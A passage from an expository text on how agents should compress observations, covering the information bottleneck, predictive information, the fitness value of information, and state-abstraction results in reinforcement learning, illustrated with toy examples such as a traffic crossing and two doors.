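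At the toy crossing, the colour of the light shares 1 bit of information with the best action and none with the colour at the next step. An encoder that gives both colours the same code therefore loses 1 bit of information about Y if Y is the best action, but none if Y is the next colour.

The bottleneck replaces the choice of d with a choice of Y. Tishby and colleagues acknowledge that Y depends on the purpose. It would be the transcript for someone building a speech recogniser and the speaker's identity for someone who wants to know who is talking. The review *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that researchers later linked the method to compression under logarithmic loss. This loss is higher the less probability the decoder gave to the true value of Y, regardless of that value's consequences. If Y includes both the colour of a light and the shape of a cloud, the bottleneck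 values each only by its bits.

### The future as the variable to keep

A system without a goal needs a Y that it can adopt without already having a purpose. The best candidate is the future. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of data:

I_pred = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

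Here S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, and the past and future have lengths T and T′. If the past and future were independent, their entropies would add up to the entropy of the whole stretch, and I_pred would be 0.

They argue for keeping this information on the grounds that acting takes time. By the time an animal moves, the moment it sensed has passed, so what it sensed can help only if it carries information about the world at the time of the action. They conclude that "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism". For example, a basketball player passes to where a teammate will be, and knowing where the teammate was is useful only because the two positions are related.

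An encoder that keeps only predictive information can discard almost all of a record. Suppose a light has two colours and keeps its colour from one frame to the next with probability 0.9. A record of 100 frames has an entropy of 47.4 bits, with 1 bit for the first frame and 0.469 for each of the other 99. Its predictive information is 0.531 bits, about 1% of the total, and all of it is in the latest frame, so the encoder can discard the earlier ones. A stream holds more predictive information when there is something to learn from it. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias, each doubling of the number of flips improves the estimate of the bias and adds about half a bit of predictive information, while the entropy of the record doubles.

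*Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, 2007) connects the idea to survival. To reach a given average fitness, an organism needs some minimum number of bits about the future of its world. It has to extract these from bits about the past, which take energy and nerve tissue to obtain, so it wastes resources on any bits that aren't predictive. Bialek and his colleagues suggest that, under reasonable conditions, organisms with the best possible trade-off between resources and fitness also have the best possible trade-off between past and future bits, though they stress that this is "only a conjecture".

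The principle is attractive because it is general. For a smoothly varying signal buried in noise, the best code for predicting the future is the best filter for removing the noise. For a stream with unknown constants, it is the best estimate of those constants. The statistics of the stream alone determine whether the encoder filters or learns, though a biologist might see these as separate tasks that serve separate needs.

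Bialek and colleagues also made a preliminary test on a blowfly. They fixed the fly to a motor and recorded from H1, a neuron that responds to horizontal motion, while the motor rotated the fly outdoors. They used nine short patterns of rotation as "futures" and led up to each one with 90 different histories. Any consistent difference between the neuron's responses before two futures had to be information about the coming rotation. On the simplifying assumption that each spike carries independent information, the neuron carried slightly more than 1 bit about the future, within a factor of two of the bottleneck limit.

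This is good evidence that a neuron can encode predictive information efficiently. It cannot show that the fly would encode predictive information over useful information, because the experimenters varied only the speed of rotation, which a flying insect needs to know.

### When bits turn into growth

There are cases in which bits have an exact value. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of evenly matched baseball games before the bookmaker hears them. The wire is noisy and gives the wrong winner with probability p and the right one with probability q = 1 − p. If the gambler bets everything each time, he will sooner or later be ruined. Suppose he bets a fraction f of his capital at even money instead. His capital then grows at a rate, in doublings per bet, of

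G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f)

The best fraction to bet is f = q − p, which gives G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q. This growth rate equals the mutual information between the wire and the result. With p at 0.2, the gambler bets 60% of his capital each time, and his capital grows by 0.278 doublings per bet, or about 21%. With p at 0.1, it grows by 0.531 doublings per bet.

Kelly knew this was a special case. In general, he writes, one has to define a cost for each kind of error, and that cost will depend on things outside the communication system. He chose gambling because it let him avoid an arbitrary cost function. The result also depends on reinvestment. If the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and he can't bet his winnings, he should maximise his expected gain rather than the expected logarithm of his capital.

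Population growth compounds because offspring have offspring. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *The fitness value of information*, consider an annual organism that must develop into one of two forms before it knows what kind of year it will face. If the wrong form always dies, the growth a population gains from a cue about the year equals the mutual information between the cue and the year, regardless of how many offspring the right form has.

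The equality fails when the wrong form can survive. Suppose both kinds of year are equally likely and the wrong form has 90% as many offspring as the right one. Without a cue, the best strategy in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model is to produce half of each form. A perfect cue then adds −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 doublings per generation. The same cue added 1 doubling when the wrong form died, although it carries 1 bit in both cases. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that, in general, the entropy of the environment is only an upper limit on the value of information about it.

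Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007), in *Information and fitness*, drop the gambling set-up and allow any fitness function f(g, s), where s is the condition outside a cell and g is the cell's internal state, such as how strongly it expresses a gene. They ask how few bits g must carry about s for the cell to reach a given average fitness. The best rule for setting g is

p(g|s) = p(g) e^(λ f(g, s)) / N(s)

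where N(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ sets how much fitness the cell must reach. The optimal encoder in rate-distortion theory has the same form, with −β d(x, z) in the exponent. Fitness has taken the place of distortion with its sign reversed.

They applied this to measurements of how *E. coli* bacteria grow on lactose. Perfect knowledge of the sugar level would raise the average growth rate by 1.6%. The cells can get about 1% with almost no information, by varying the gene's expression at random over a suitable range. Less than 1 bit gets them most of the rest, but the last 0.1% takes well over 1 bit. Near the maximum, each halving of the remaining shortfall takes another half a bit for every gene the cell controls. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a simpler model, where each further bit adds less to fitness than the one before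 but always adds something.

So evolution can select for bits, as Taylor and colleagues argue. But every bit in these results is about something the payoff depends on: the winner of the game, the kind of year or the level of sugar. The results don't give a value to bits about anything else, which make up most of what an animal could predict.

### Two doors

For example, food is behind one of two doors on each trial, and an agent opens one of them. Before the agent chooses, its encoder observes two bits but can pass on only one.

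The background bit stays the same from one trial to the next with probability 0.9, and it affects nothing. The signal bit is set by a new coin flip on every trial. It indicates a door, and the food is behind that door with probability 0.8. While the encoder is learning, the agent opens doors at random.

Suppose first that the encoder is trained to predict the next background bit and the next signal bit, but not food. The next background bit has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the present background bit reduces this to h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the present background bit carries 0.531 bits of information about the future. The present signal bit carries none, because the next signal bit is a new coin flip. An encoder trained to keep predictive information therefore passes on the background bit. Predicting further ahead doesn't change this, because later signal bits are coin flips too.

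The argument that the past matters only through the future still holds here. The signal carries information about the future state of the world (what the agent will find behind the door) but not about the future sensory stream, which is all the encoder had to predict.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent sense the food and to make it one more thing to predict. An agent that opens doors at random finds food half the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Given both the door it opened and the signal, the chance of food is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the entropy falls to h(0.2) = 0.722. The signal now carries 0.278 bits. (The encoder has to take the action into account. If it doesn't know which door the agent opened, the chance of food is ½ whatever the signal was, and the signal again carries nothing.)

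| Bit passed on | Bits about the next background and signal | Bits about food, given the door opened | Food found per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.531 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Signal | 0 | 0.278 | 0.8 |

The background still scores higher, at 0.531 to 0.278. But an agent that receives the signal opens the indicated door and finds food on 80% of trials, compared with 50% for an agent that receives the background, the same rate as guessing.

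The encoder's choice changes only if something gives the bits about food more weight. If each of those bits counts w times, the signal scores 0.278w, which exceeds the background's 0.531 once w is above about 1.9. The amount of food doesn't provide this weight, because the numbers of bits are the same whether there is a feast or a crumb behind the door.

Prediction could still get the right answer by luck. If the background repeated with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9, it would carry only 0.189 bits, and the encoder would choose the signal without any weight. The encoder's choice would change because the background became less predictable, even though the background never affected the agent and the food was no more important than before. Trained networks also spend limited capacity on predictable things that don't matter to the task.

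The unweighted count would be right for Kelly's gambler if a bookmaker offered even money on the next background bit as well as on the location of the food. Kelly's formula gives the same two figures, 0.531 for a wire that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.278 for one that is wrong 20% of the time, so the gambler would do better to choose the background bit. The agent has no way to bet on the background, so the unweighted count is wrong for it.

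The signal carries at most 0.278 bits about all the later sensations that food causes, taken together, however many there are. An animal that eats will taste the food, feel full and have energy for hours, but the signal affects these sensations only through the food, and mutual information cannot grow along such a chain.

The reply works better for a system that scores each sensation separately and adds up the results, as pixel-by-pixel losses do. Two sensors that each registered the food exactly would then give the signal a score of 0.556, just above the background's score. Adding the second sensor has the same effect as giving the signal a weight of 2. A body with many receptors for the things it needs could therefore make a predictor favour them, but then evolution has put the goal structure into the sensors.

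An agent therefore needs a measure of how much an outcome matters as well as a way to sense it. The measure can be a single known reward or a set of possible rewards, since either can favour some bits over others. Bartlett and colleagues describe an approach that bases this measure on survival. One scrambles part of the information that an agent has about its environment and checks whether the agent becomes less able to keep itself going. Only information whose loss reduces that ability counts as "semantic information".

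Bartlett and colleagues review simulations of foraging in which a little noise in the food sensors left the expected lifetime unchanged, and lifetimes fell only once the noise passed a threshold. If the agent at the two doors needed food to live, scrambling the background would not affect it, but scrambling the signal would cut its food from 0.8 to 0.5 per trial. Although Bartlett and colleagues emphasise that this standard follows from how the organism works and is not imposed from outside, it is still a form of goal structure.

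### When nothing has to go

This argument assumes that the encoder can pass on only one of the two bits. If it can pass on both, the agent can learn to ignore the background and will find food on 80% of trials. Rakelly and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for encoders that have unlimited capacity and take the action into account when predicting. But even with spare capacity, an encoder that keeps only predictive bits may drop the signal if food is not among the things it predicts, because it then cannot distinguish the signal from noise.

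If the encoder keeps everything, whatever learns from the code has to find the signal in it, which would be unnecessary if the encoder passed on the signal alone. Suppose the code has 1,000 bits, one of which is the signal. A learner that estimates a separate value for every possible code has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values to estimate and will almost certainly never see the same code twice. A learner that assumes a single bit indicates the right door needs far fewer trials, but still at least 36 on average, because picking out one of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits of information and each trial provides at most 0.278 bits.

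## When a representation is sufficient for action

Many codes lie between one that keeps everything and one that keeps too little. Reinforcement learning has an exact way to compare them, which is to check each pair of states that a code merges, or aliases, and see whether the merging can reduce the agent's reward.

### Five kinds of state abstraction

Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman put this subject in order in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). A state abstraction is an encoder φ that maps every state to one of a smaller number of abstract states. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the five main kinds. From the most cautious to the boldest, they merge two states only if the states have

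- the same rewards and the same transitions (the "model" abstraction)
- the same action values under every policy (Qπ)
- the same optimal value for every action (Q*)
- the same best action, with the same value (a*)
- the same best action (π*).

Walsh and colleagues compare the last three in a small grid world. Besides its position, X and Y, the agent has a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. One action, which is never worth taking, changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. The Q* abstraction has to keep the colour because the value of that action depends on it. The a* abstraction keeps only X and Y, and the π* abstraction keeps only X.

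The π* abstraction can express the best policy by definition, but an agent using it may be unable to learn that policy. At the fork in the road, the encoder merged a junction worth 10 on the left with one worth 1 on the right. An agent that has tried both roads equally often values the merged junction at 5.5 (ignoring discounting). If the right-hand road also has a bonus of 2, the agent expects 5.5 on the left and 7.5 on the right, so it turns right and earns 3 instead of 10. More practice doesn't correct this, because once the agent always turns right, it learns that the merged junction is worth 1 and expects 1 on the left and 3 on the right.

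*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a four-state example of the same problem. Two actions lead to different states that the encoder has merged, so the action with the larger immediate reward looks better even when it leads to the worse state. Walsh and colleagues note that planning can fail as well as Q-learning, because the best policy for the merged states can be suboptimal for the original states.

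Jong and Stone also use a simulated taxi, which loses 1 point per step and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. Until the passenger is on board, the destination doesn't affect the best action, so a π* abstraction can ignore it. But the taxi loses more points on a longer ride, so the destination still affects Q*. To address this, they use the merged code only inside a temporary routine, such as driving to the passenger. A higher-level learner with access to the full state decides when to start the routine, so it can learn to avoid routines that rely on a bad merger.

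An abstraction that keeps Q* needs no such protection. Q-learning corrects its estimate for a code and an action towards

r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. If all the states behind a code have the same Q*, they agree on the correct estimate, so it doesn't matter which of them the agent was in. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning then converges to a policy that is optimal in the original problem. With the a* abstraction, Q-learning may fail to converge unless the agent gathers its data with a fixed policy, though the policy it arrives at is still optimal.

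Rakelly and colleagues extend the Q* criterion to more than one goal. An encoder is Q*-sufficient for a set of rewards R if, for every reward r in R,

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*ᵣ(s₁, a) = Q*ᵣ(s₂, a) for every action a

Whether a code is sufficient therefore depends on the set of rewards. A code that is sufficient for one reward may be useless for another, and the larger the set of rewards, the fewer pairs of states an encoder can safely merge.

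### Bisimulation

The model abstraction rests on an idea that computer scientists call bisimulation. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, give two conditions that any merged states s₁ and s₂ must meet for every action a:

- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), so the rewards are the same.
- P(z′ | s₁, a) = P(z′ | s₂, a) for every abstract state z′, so the two states have the same probability of leading to each code.

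The second condition allows the next states to differ, as long as the encoder merges them too. If both conditions hold, the abstract states form a smaller Markov decision process whose optimal policy is also optimal in the original.

One can find the coarsest such code by splitting groups of states. Suppose that in the toy crossing, a camera gives the car a bonus of 1 or a fine of 10 one step after it crosses.

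1. Put all the states in one group: waiting at red, waiting at green, across on red, across on green, and finished.
2. Split the group by reward. Across on red (−10) and across on green (1) now stand alone, while both waiting states stay with the finished state, because all three bring an immediate reward of 0.
3. Split the groups by where the actions lead. Going leads from red to the fine and from green to the bonus, so the two waiting states separate from each other and from the finished state.
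4. Repeat until no group splits.

The shape of a cloud drifting over the crossing would never split a group, because it changes neither the rewards nor the chance of reaching any group. Without step 2, all states would stay in a single group, because every action from that group leads back to it. The reward makes the first distinctions, and prediction then extends them to earlier states.

Hardly any two states in a real street meet these conditions exactly. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies encoders that merge nearly alike states, and shows that the agent's behaviour can stay close to optimal if the states are alike in the right respects. Congeduti and Oliehoek point out that merging states with different transitions generally destroys the Markov property, so what happens next depends on how the agent reached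 the merged state. A common shortcut treats the merged state as a fixed mixture of its members, which is how the two junctions were assigned a value of 5.5. The resulting policy can lose an arbitrary amount of reward.

### Value equivalence

Bisimulation still keeps some distinctions that make no difference to an agent's choices. Suppose a car on a bridge always reaches depot B, where the reward is 5. A car in a tunnel is equally likely to reach depot A, where the reward is 10, or depot C, where it is 0. Bisimulation distinguishes the bridge from the tunnel because they lead to depots with different rewards. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected value of driving on is 4.5 from either place.

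Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a looser standard, which applies to a learned model of the world rather than to an encoder. To work out how good a policy is, a planner repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here v is the planner's current estimate of each state's value, A is the action that policy π chooses in state s, and S′ is the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same update for every policy in Π and every function in V.

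Suppose V contains only the function that assigns the three depots values of 10, 5 and 0. A model in which cars from both the bridge and the tunnel end up at depot B is then value equivalent to the real world, although it is wrong about the tunnel. This model can treat the two places as one. If depot C's value later rises to 4, the tunnel becomes worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and the bridge stays at 4.5, but the simplified model would still give both places the same value.

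Grimm and colleagues show that the more policies and functions a model must be right for, the less it can be simplified, and that only the true model is right for all of them. In a world with ten states and two actions, 180 numbers determine the transition probabilities. If the policies in Π cover both actions, requiring value equivalence for five independent functions leaves at most 100 of these numbers free, and requiring it for ten leaves none.

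Models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, regardless of what the model is for. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model has limited capacity, maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even though one is available. The encoder at the two doors had the same problem when it used its only bit to record the background. Grimm and colleagues also ran experiments in a small maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task. They gathered data with random actions, fitted models of restricted capacity by maximum likelihood and by value equivalence, and trained a policy on each model. The value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, especially when capacity was tight.

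The functions in V need not come from one particular reward. Some experiments used the values of randomly generated policies, which depend on the reward. Others used randomly generated neural networks or the features from which the agent builds its value estimates, neither of which depends on the reward. An agent that can only form value estimates from 20 features gains nothing from a model that is accurate about anything else, so the agent's limits can determine what the model may leave out. This works only if those features already include what the reward will depend on.

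The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), relaxes the requirement so that a model only has to give each policy its correct long-run value. Several models can then meet the requirement even when it covers every policy, and all of them support optimal planning for the given reward, though they can omit much of the environment.

### Predicting rewards, codes and observations

In practice a learner receives a training objective instead of a list of states to merge. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, worked out which objectives lead to which kinds of code. Their encoder reads the whole history h of observations and actions, so the results also hold where a single frame doesn't show everything. They use four conditions on the code z = φ(h):

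- Reward prediction: z and the action determine the expected reward as well as h and the action do.
- Next-representation prediction: z and the action determine the probability of each next code as well as h and the action do. This is the exact form of latent self-prediction.
- Next-observation prediction: the same holds for the next observation.
- Recurrence: the encoder can compute the next code from the present code, the action and the next observation, without looking at anything older.

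A code is self-predictive if it meets the conditions of reward prediction and next-representation prediction, which together amount to bisimulation when the state is fully observed. A code is observation-predictive if it meets the conditions of reward prediction, next-observation prediction and recurrence. The belief state is the classic case. Ni and colleagues prove a chain of implications:

observation-predictive → self-predictive → keeps Q* → keeps the optimal policy

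The first arrow holds because of recurrence, which means that the current code, the action and the next observation determine the next code. If the current code and the action also determine the probabilities of the next observation, then they determine the probabilities of the next code. The second arrow holds because a self-predictive code defines a smaller decision problem, with its own rewards and transitions, that has the same optimal values as the original. The third holds because the best action is the one with the highest Q*.

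None of the arrows can be reversed, as examples from this and earlier sections show.

| Pair of states | Observation-predictive code | Self-predictive code | Code that keeps Q* | Code that keeps the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction under a lasting white or grey cloud | keeps apart | may merge | may merge | may merge |
| Bridge and tunnel | keeps apart | keeps apart | may merge | may merge |
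| Junctions worth 10 and 1 | keeps apart | keeps apart | keeps apart | may merge |
| Waiting at red and at green | keeps apart | keeps apart | keeps apart | keeps apart |

Recurrence, which means that each new code can be computed from just the previous code and the latest observation, matters when something is hidden. Suppose a pedestrian has walked behind a parked van and can't reappear until two frames later. The next frame will show the van whether she is there or not, so a code can forget her and still predict that frame perfectly. One frame later, the code must include her to predict whether she reappears, but the encoder can't recover her from the old code or from a picture of a van. A recurrent code that always predicts the next observation therefore has to remember her throughout. Recurrent networks, which carry a running memory, meet this condition by design, but transformers, the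 networks behind most language models, don't.

Both predictive codes are defined partly by reward prediction, and Q* cannot be defined without a reward. In the example of the two doors, if the agent senses only the background and the signal, a code that keeps just the background meets the conditions of next-observation prediction and recurrence but fails at reward prediction. Ni and colleagues identify one case in which reward prediction does not have to be required separately. This is when the state is fully observed and can be reconstructed exactly from the code, so the code has discarded nothing about the state.

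Next-representation prediction is even weaker on its own. An encoder that gives every history the same code c predicts its next code perfectly, because that code is always c. It puts all histories in a single group, as bisimulation does when the reward is left out. Researchers call this failure collapse. It is a risk in practice because an encoder that trains on its own output can reduce its error by making that output less varied.

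The common remedy is to treat the next code as a fixed target. The learner then adjusts the encoder only to move the prediction towards the next code, not to move the next code towards the prediction. Ni and colleagues prove that, for linear encoders under idealised training, this keeps initially independent directions of the code independent. In simulated robot tasks with 50-number codes, they found that the codes lost many independent directions without this remedy and far fewer with it. A code that avoids collapse can still be insufficient, because it can vary in 50 independent ways without any of them being the colour of the traffic light.

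Minimizing the usual training loss also doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. With squared error, the best prediction is the average next code, so in a world with chance events the learner may match only that average. If the encoder codes the depots as 10, 5 and 0, the average next code is 5 from both the bridge and the tunnel. A learner that predicts averages can then give the bridge and tunnel the same code, although exact prediction of the next representation would require separating them.

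The most useful of the theorems goes in the other direction. If a code meets the condition of next-representation prediction and supports the correct Q*, one can recover the reward without ever training the code to predict it:

reward(z, a) = Q*(z, a) − γ × E[max Q*(z′, a′)]

At the toy crossing, the value of waiting is 9/11. The discounted average of the best values at the next step is also 9/11, so the recovered reward for waiting is correctly 0. Small errors in Q* cause only small errors in the recovered reward. If the code predicts its successors exactly and each Q* estimate is off by at most 0.1, the recovered reward is off by at most 0.19 at this discount factor.

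So a designer can add next-representation prediction to an ordinary reinforcement learner without a separate reward predictor. Ni and colleagues tested this on 20 grid-world tasks that hide part of the state and give a reward only on completion. Encoders trained on the reward and next-representation prediction together did markedly better on average than encoders trained first to predict rewards and next representations, then frozen while the agent learned its values. The theorem shows only that the two approaches have the same aim, so it doesn't explain why the joint approach learned faster.

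### Three objectives without reward

Rakelly and colleagues examine three objectives that researchers use to train encoders without reward. For each one, they check whether every code that maximises it is Q*-sufficient. In their formulas, Zₜ is the code at step t and Aₜ is the action.

Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), is the number of bits that the current code and action carry about the next code. Maximising it avoids collapse, because a constant code scores 0. Rakelly and colleagues prove that any code that maximises forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state.

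Their proof works through the information that a code carries about the return. For encoders that always give a state the same code, there is a shorter argument. Write S and S′ for the present and next states, and Z and Z′ for their codes. Encoding can't add information, so

I(Z′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; S, A)

A code that simply copies the state makes all three quantities equal, so any code that maximises the first must also make them equal. The code and the action then contain as much information about the next state as the present state and the action do. Two states that the code merges must therefore have the same probability of leading to each next state under any given action, so they have the same Q* for any reward that depends on the states the agent reaches.

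This strong guarantee requires the encoder to keep everything that helps predict any part of the next state, including the cloud. It can drop only what has no bearing on the future, such as noise that is fresh at every step. An encoder that kept less would not preserve Q* for all rewards. If it merged two states and one was more likely than the other to lead to some third state, some reward would give the two different values. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that the code could not be smaller even if it only had to support the optimal policy for every reward.

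The result is compatible with Ni and colleagues' insistence on reward prediction because it assumes that reward is a function of the state and that the encoder learns from the whole state. Whatever determines the reward is then already among the things to predict. In the two-door example, these assumptions hold only if food is part of the state.

The second objective, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), leaves out the action. It measures how much information the present code carries about the code k steps later. Rakelly and colleagues prove it insufficient with a world of four states and two actions. From s₀ and s₃, the agent's action takes it to either s₁ or s₂, and from s₁ and s₂, its action takes it to either s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward, and the agent needs opposite actions to reach it from s₀ and from s₃.

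Suppose the agent chooses its actions at random, so that all four states are equally common. When the action is unknown, s₁ and s₂ are equally likely to follow either s₀ or s₃. If the encoder keeps all four states apart, the uncertainty about the next code is 2 bits, and knowing the present code removes 1 bit. Merging s₀ and s₃ lowers the uncertainty about the next code to 1.5 bits. It also lowers the uncertainty that remains once the present code is known, from 1 bit to 0.5, because s₁ and s₂ now always lead to the merged code. Knowing the present code therefore still removes 1 bit, so the objective does not favor keeping s₀ and s₃ apart. But an agent with the merged code has to treat both states alike, and planning with it yields a return of 0.5 instead of the optimal 1.0.

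Forward information does distinguish the two codes. The objective reaches 2 bits when the encoder keeps all four states separate, because the state and action then determine the next state, but only 1 bit when the encoder merges s₀ and s₃.

The same thing can happen to anything the agent sets directly. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of headlights that bring a reward in rain and a penalty in sunshine. If a driver switches them on or off at random at every step, their present setting does not help predict their later setting, so an encoder that ignores actions can discard the present setting.

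Inverse information, the third objective, measures how much a later code reveals about what the agent did. It is I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), the information that the code k steps later adds about the action, given the present code. A code trained this way can ignore clouds and other exogenous features because they don't help identify the action. But the reward may depend on a feature that the agent doesn't control, such as the color of a traffic light.

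At the toy crossing, a code could use three values: waiting, across on green, and across on red. A car that was waiting must have gone if it is now across and waited if it is not. The code therefore identifies every action and achieves the maximum, even though it doesn't distinguish red from green for a waiting car. With this code, the car's best policy is again never to move.

Rakelly and colleagues show that one can't repair this by also requiring the code to predict the reward of the present state. The three-value code already does so, because waiting brings 0 at either colour. Their own counterexample has two states with equal immediate rewards, where opposite actions lead to the high reward. Merging them again reduces the return from 1.0 to 0.5. (They also observed both kinds of failure in a simple video game.)

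Ni and colleagues' version of reward prediction would do better at the crossing because it includes the action. Going brings a reward of −10 at red and 1 at green, so the code has to separate the two colours. If the camera delivers the reward a step late, the immediate reward for going is 0 at either colour, and even this version no longer has to separate them. Predicting the next representation then has to carry the distinction back to the current one, as in the splitting procedure for bisimulation.

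All three results assume that the training data reach every state, the encoder sees the full state, the code can be any size, and the learner models all the probabilities exactly and finds a code that maximises the objective. These ideal conditions strengthen the two negative results, since an objective that can fail under them offers no guarantee in worse ones, but they weaken the positive result. For example, maximising forward information no longer ensures that the code keeps the signal at the two doors if the code is limited to one bit.

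The data requirement is also easy to violate. Suppose an encoder for the toy crossing learns only from drivers who always go at green and wait at red. The action then reveals the colour. Whenever a driver goes, the car ends up across on green, and whenever a driver waits, the next colour is equally likely to be red or green. Because the encoder receives the action, keeping the colour as well does not improve its predictions. A code that merges red and green therefore also maximises forward information.

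## When what is predictable is not what is relevant

Two properties determine how an agent should treat a feature of the world. A feature is controllable if the agent's actions change it and exogenous if they don't. It is relevant if the reward depends on it, directly or through later events. A driver encounters features with all four combinations of these properties.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
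|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the car's speed | the volume of the radio |
| Exogenous | the colour of a traffic light | the clouds |

Relevance depends on the goal, so clouds matter to a glider pilot but not at the toy crossing. Predictability is a separate property. Clouds are easy to forecast from one frame to the next because they drift smoothly, while the light at the crossing is an independent coin flip at every step. An encoder that learns by prediction can therefore err by keeping the irrelevant clouds or by dropping the relevant light.

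### Predictable backgrounds

In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) asked when an encoder can learn from video alone, with no record of actions. They start with a world without a moving background, modeled as a block Markov decision process with a finite number of hidden states. Each state can produce many images, but each image can come from only one state, so a perfect encoder exists that maps every image to the state that produced it. Images of the same state differ only through noise that is fresh in every frame, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

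They analyse two ways of training the encoder. Forward prediction learns to produce a later frame from the code of the present one. Temporal contrast learns to tell whether the second of two frames really followed the first or came from another video. Misra and colleagues prove that both methods recover the hidden states, with an error that shrinks as the number of videos grows, if

- the videos show every reachable state often enough
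- the people in the videos respond to the state and not to the noise
- the networks can express the correct predictions
- any two states differ in which frames are likely to follow them.

An agent that then learns a task from the frozen codes needs about as many episodes as one that sees the states. Rakelly and colleagues showed that prediction without actions can fail in a four-state world. The last condition excludes that world because two of its states have the same successors when the agent acts at random.

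The guarantee no longer holds once the background has dynamics of its own, like a flock of geese behind someone walking along a pavement. Misra and colleagues prove this with a construction that can be pictured as ten lamps. The agent controls one lamp and receives a reward of 1 if that lamp ends up lit. Each of the other lamps switches at random with probability 1/3. The people in the videos happen to choose their actions so that the controlled lamp also switches a third of the time. The video then looks the same whichever lamp they control, so a learner cannot tell which one it is from any amount of video.

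To be safe for every choice of the controlled lamp, an encoder has to distinguish all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of lamps. If it has only 512 codes, the proof guarantees that the agent loses at least 0.025 of its reward on average for at least one choice. The loss can be much larger. If the encoder ignored one lamp, the agent would lose 0.5 whenever that lamp was the controlled one. Each extra lamp doubles both the number of codes needed and the number of values that a simple learner has to estimate.

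Recordings that include the actions make this problem easy. If the learner knows how a lamp responds to an action, each recorded step has a 4/9 chance of ruling out any given wrong lamp, so ten steps identify the right one at least 97% of the time. In this sense, learning from video can be exponentially harder than learning from recordings with actions.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Misra and colleagues also work out a milder one, in which the encoder can pass on only one bit, describing either the agent's state or the background. Suppose each of 10 noisy pixels shows one of these two features, with an error rate of 20%. A forward predictor loses 0.278 bits for every pixel whose feature the encoder drops, so it does better when the encoder keeps whichever feature sets more pixels. If the background sets seven of the ten, that feature is the background. Temporal contrast favours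 neither feature, even if the background sets only one pixel, because both are equally useful for telling whether two frames belong together.

Experiments showed a similar result. In GridWorld, an agent that sees only its surroundings has to reach a yellow key within 12 steps, and in two ViZDoom games it shoots monsters from a first-person view. Misra and colleagues trained encoders on video from each game, using either forward prediction or a contrastive method. They froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train agents on the encoders' outputs. Both methods worked when the images were clean. The researchers then added ten coloured diamonds that started each episode in random positions and moved along predictable paths. Agents that used the contrastive encoders failed completely. Agents that used forward prediction still learned, but did much worse in GridWorld, and larger or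 more numerous diamonds hurt them further. When the diamonds jumped to new random positions at every step, the agents using forward prediction lost very little performance, so the harm came more from the diamonds' predictability than from the clutter.

A method that learns from recorded actions produced the best codes in every task. Islam, Tomar and colleagues introduced it in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (2022) and called it ACRO, short for "agent-centric representations for offline RL", where "offline" means that the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. A network receives the codes of two frames, one several steps after the other, and predicts the action that the agent took at the first. A goose flying in the background doesn't help predict the action, so the encoder can drop it even if its flight is predictable.

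If the frames are always one step apart, the encoder can give the same code to two squares of an empty grid that are two or more moves apart, because identifying a single move never requires distinguishing them. With longer gaps, the network needs the agent's starting position to infer which way it first moved. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) objects that designers still have to choose the maximum gap, and that their choice can leave out information needed for control.

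ACRO's codes cover more than the agent's own body. When Islam and colleagues added a block that the agent could push or pull, the code also recorded the block's position. In another test, the images showed nine independent agents, and the recorded actions controlled only one of them. ACRO beat the other methods tested.

They also prove that background information can do harm even when the code contains everything the agent needs. Many offline methods improve their value estimates step by step, as Q-learning does, and the usual guarantee that they converge requires that the code can express every new estimate. A code that also describes part of the background may not meet this requirement.

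All of this depends on the assumption that neither the reward nor the recorded behaviour depends on exogenous features. Islam and colleagues themselves describe people crossing the road as "extremely relevant" to a car in a city, although the car doesn't control them. ACRO might keep information about pedestrians if the recorded drivers braked for them, because it helps to explain the braking, but could discard it if the drivers ignored them, since it wouldn't help to explain their actions.

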